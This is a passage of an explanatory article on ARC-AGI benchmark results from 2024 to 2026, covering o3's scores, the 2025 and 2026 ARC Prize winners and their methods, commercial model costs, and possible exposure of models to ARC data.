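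In December 2024, o3 scored well above all of these systems, with 75.7% in one run and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize puts the cost of the first run at $26 a task, compared with about 10 cents for a contest entry and $5 for paying a person. The second run cost $4,560 a task. ARC Prize later revised the prices behind both figures. OpenAI had not explained how the model worked, but Chollet speculated that it searched through possible chains of reasoning in words.

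OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks. This was not an unfair advantage over the contest entrants, who also trained on those tasks, but ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It used less computing, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At its high setting, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for an official score.

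## The 2025 ARC Prize: 24% on a harder test, and what overtook it

The first contest on ARC-AGI-2 ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025 and attracted 1,455 teams. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with 24.03%. This was less than half the winning score of 2024, but the new test was harder, and the ARChitects' winning program from 2024 scored only 2.5% on it.

### Why the new tasks are harder

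Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the organisers removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle.

Removing the easier puzzles could explain much of the drop. Together, the entries in the 2020 contest had solved 49 of the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. If the ARChitects solved all 49 in 2024, their 53.5% included only 4.5 of the other 51 tasks, or 9%. They probably missed some of the 49, so their score on the other tasks was probably higher, but a high score on ARC-AGI-1 could still depend heavily on its easier half.

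Tasks that combine rules are difficult for a different reason. In the invented task below, coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns, and any row they fill then changes to colour 1.

```
Example pair 1         Example pair 2         Test input
2 0 2     0 0 0        2 0 0     0 0 0        2 0 0
0 2 0  →  0 0 0        0 0 2  →  2 0 0        2 2 0
0 0 0     1 1 1        2 0 0     2 0 2        0 0 2
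```

The answer has an empty top row, then 2 0 0, then 1 1 1. The full row of 2s that triggers the colour change exists only between the two steps, so none of the grids show it. A solver has to work out the first rule before it can see any reason for the second.

Brute-force search becomes vastly slower when rules are combined. Joining two three-step rules means searching six steps deep, which takes months instead of seconds.

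Language models also score lower, and the drop is larger than the number of rules alone would predict. The ARChitects' program solved 56.0% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. If it had the same chance with each rule in a combined task, it would solve 31% of tasks with two rules and 18% of tasks with three. Its actual score was only 2.5%, so the individual rules must also be harder, or their interaction must add difficulty.

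Scores on ARC-AGI-1 don't convert to scores on ARC-AGI-2 at a fixed ratio. The ARChitects' score fell by a factor of 22 and the 2020 winner's by a factor of 11. According to Chollet and colleagues, the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a drop by a factor of less than six. It came out after ARC-AGI-2, so its design could take the new tasks into account. NVARC's system would presumably have beaten 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but the ratios vary too much to estimate by how much.

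### How NVARC's system worked

The team's members were Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. According to NVIDIA, they fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights, half as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. ARC Prize (2025) describes the full system as an ensemble that combined an improved version of the ARChitects' method with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

The preparation relied heavily on artificial puzzles. The ARChitects had avoided newly invented puzzles in 2024, but the case for using them was stronger with ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues took its public training tasks from ARC-AGI-1, so those tasks probably give little practice in combining rules.

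During the contest run, the language model went through test-time training, as the ARChitects' had done. The recursive part worked differently. In its published form, the Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer and a separate working state, and improves them in rounds:

1. Update the working state several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous working state.
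2. Revise the answer, using the new working state.
3. Repeat, for up to 16 rounds.

The recursive model has a chance to correct early mistakes because it can change any part of its answer in a later round, unlike a language model that writes a grid one cell at a time.

The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8% by itself. If NVARC's version was about as strong, and solved only tasks that the language model missed, the language model would still have solved about 16%, so it would account for at least two-thirds of the final score. This rough estimate ignores any tasks the ensemble solved only because both parts favoured an answer that neither would have submitted alone.

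Even 16% is more than six times what the ARChitects' 2024 program scored on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC had a different base model, far more artificial puzzles and about twice the computing allowance. The final scores don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

### The runners-up

| Place | Team | Score (private evaluation set) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% |
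| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% |

The ARChitects replaced their 2024 model with a masked-diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden parts of its training data. It can therefore start from a blank output grid and fill in the cells in any order. Their version also represents the grid in two dimensions rather than as a line of text, so the model can more easily recognise when one cell is directly below another. The program feeds the model's answers back into it to improve them, then rates the candidates from several perspectives, much as the 2024 system did.

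MindsAI kept test-time training and voting across altered copies, and added new methods for the initial training. It also used tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the software divides text into tokens and so discourages the model from relying on one division.

NVARC led the ARChitects by nine tasks out of 120. That is a clearer lead than the two-point gap at the top in 2024, but still not many tasks.

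### Leaderboard scores and final scores

Some sources credit NVARC with a higher score, either 27.64% or 29.72%, and Giotto.ai led an interim table with 27.08%. All three figures are possible scores on 120 tasks with partial credit, but that doesn't show which set they came from, because the semi-private and private sets both have 120 tasks. The contest rules are better evidence, because each team received only one final score on the private tasks.

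| Team | Figure | Equivalent in tasks | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | 28⅚ | final score, private set |
| NVARC | 27.64% | 33⅙ | leaderboard, semi-private set |
| NVARC | 29.72% | 35⅔ | another run, probably on the semi-private set |
| Giotto.ai | 27.08% | 32½ | leaderboard, semi-private set |
| MindsAI | 12.64% | 15⅙ | final score, private set |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 18½ | leaderboard, semi-private set |

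NVIDIA calls 24.03% a "public leaderboard" score, but ARC Prize lists it as the private result. ARC Prize gives two figures for MindsAI, 12.64% in its results table and 15.42% in a summary of the team's method.

If the table is right, NVARC and MindsAI each scored about three points lower in the final scoring than on the leaderboard. Some drop is normal when teams choose their best leaderboard run, since that run was probably a little lucky. The drops are also small enough that differences between the two sets of tasks could explain them.

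Giotto.ai is not among the prizewinners, probably because it never qualified. Teams had to publish their code before receiving a final score, and Giotto.ai may have preferred to keep its method private, as MindsAI had the year before. To finish below fifth place, its system would have had to lose three-quarters of its leaderboard score on private tasks of similar difficulty, which is hard to believe.

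### Commercial models in late 2025

Commercial models had already scored above 24% by the time ARC Prize announced the winners. ARC Prize tested these models outside the contest, on the semi-private set.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC (private set) | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's solver | 54% | $31 |

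At these prices, all the commercial systems would have exceeded the contest's limit of about 21 cents a task, even if the rules had allowed internet access. Gemini 3 Pro scored seven points higher than NVARC's system but cost four times as much.

Poetiq's solver is software that wraps around an existing model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how the solver has GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, checks the result, fixes any errors and combines several independent runs. With Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the score by 23 points and the cost by a factor of 38. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a task. One critic pointed out that the solver was specific to ARC and might be of little use elsewhere. Poetiq acknowledged that the solver was specialised but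 said the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

Chollet and colleagues call this cycle of trying, checking and improving a "refinement loop" and regard it as the main theme of 2025. They also apply the term to test-time training, the Tiny Recursive Model and the long reasoning of commercial models. But more refinement is not always necessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro needed only 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

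### Had the commercial models absorbed ARC data?

The organisers found a sign of ARC data in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their test prompt presents each grid as rows of numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model labelled 3 "Green" and 6 "Magenta", as ARC's own displays do. Other systems assign colours differently. The standard codes for text terminals, for example, use 3 for yellow and 6 for cyan. The model very probably learned the ARC colours from ARC material in its training data.

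That is good evidence of exposure to ARC, but not of exposure to the hidden tasks, because anyone can download the public puzzles, and discussions and code mentioning their colours have been online for years. Chollet and colleagues suspect a subtler problem, which is that if the public and hidden tasks are too alike, a model that has practised extensively on the public ones can do well on the hidden ones without having seen them. They believe this was helping models on both tests, but could not say by how much, or whether any company had done it deliberately.

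Contest entrants also trained on public ARC tasks, and NVARC made more puzzles for practice, so comparing their entries with commercial models is fairer than it may seem. For both, exposure to ARC data mainly weakens the claim that a high score reflects skill on unfamiliar problems.

### The 2026 contest

In 2026, contest entries overtook those commercial scores too. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, 7½ tasks more than the 102 needed to reach 85%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, with Tufa Labs in second place. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

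ARC Prize offered $425,000 for first place, up from $25,000 the year before. It also offered a $200,000 bonus to the first eligible solution to reach 85%, though Faisal reports that the four teams shared $150,000, so the terms must have changed. In total, 8,466 teams entered the contests on ARC-AGI-2 and its successor, ARC-AGI-3. The larger field probably helped, as it had in 2024.

All the winning solutions are open source and run offline, but neither Faisal nor EconoTimes explains how Chen's works. Frieder describes another leading entry in more detail. That entry scored 87.22% on the leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks, so its score is not directly comparable with Chen's final result.

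Frieder's system uses induction. Several copies of a language model work on a task independently as agents, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A refiner stage then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids. The basic cycle resembles Poetiq's, but Frieder's system has to run offline on the contest's hardware.

The main obstacle was the size of the language model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion weights, 44 times as many as NVARC's. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would need about 352 gigabytes of memory, while the four L4 GPUs have 96 gigabytes between them. Frieder combined several techniques to make it fit and run fast enough:

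- **Pruning:** The model consists partly of "experts", sub-networks that handle different pieces of text. Removing some of them makes it smaller.
- **Quantization:** The system stores the weights of the remaining experts in only three bits each. At that precision, even all 176 billion weights would take up just 66 gigabytes.
- **Distillation:** Further training helps the compressed model recover accuracy that it lost through the rounding.
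- **Memory management:** The system moves part of the record of earlier text from the GPUs to the computer's main memory. It also saves each agent's session while a program runs, so that the model does not have to reread everything afterwards.
- **Speculative drafting:** A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together instead of producing them one by one.

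A run has 12 hours for 240 tasks, an average of three minutes each, so the extra speed gives the agents more time to test and correct programs. One of the final submissions also used a model trained on records of the agents' earlier work with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts.

### What accounts for the rise

The score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% because teams got more out of the available computing, not because they had better hardware. Entries in both years ran on four L4 GPUs. The cost of computing was not an obstacle.

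Writing programs adds little if the search is weak. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network, which scored 13.33% on the public tasks at about $0.000035 a task. They then combined it with NVARC's system, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, only about four points above the 27.64% that NVARC probably scored there alone.

Small models trained from scratch also improved. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights scored 35.69% on the leaderboard. With better training and design, a small model can therefore beat NVARC's score with about a fiftieth as many weights, but this one still scored more than 50 points below Frieder's system.

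A strong base model that can write and correct its own programs probably accounts for most of that gap. The best evidence for the effect of program writing comes from Poetiq, whose solver raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. This suggests that program writing and repeated runs together added about 20 points to the score of a leading model in late 2025. The rise from 54% to 87% would then come mostly from better base models and further training. This division is rough, because a model that is better at programming also gains more from testing its programs.

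Engineering made this combination possible within the contest's limits. In their report on 2025, Chollet and colleagues had judged engineering to be the main barrier to reaching 85%, and Frieder's account largely supports that judgment. The base model would not have fitted on the GPUs without compression. But the entry also depended on an openly available model strong enough to be worth compressing, and Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices.
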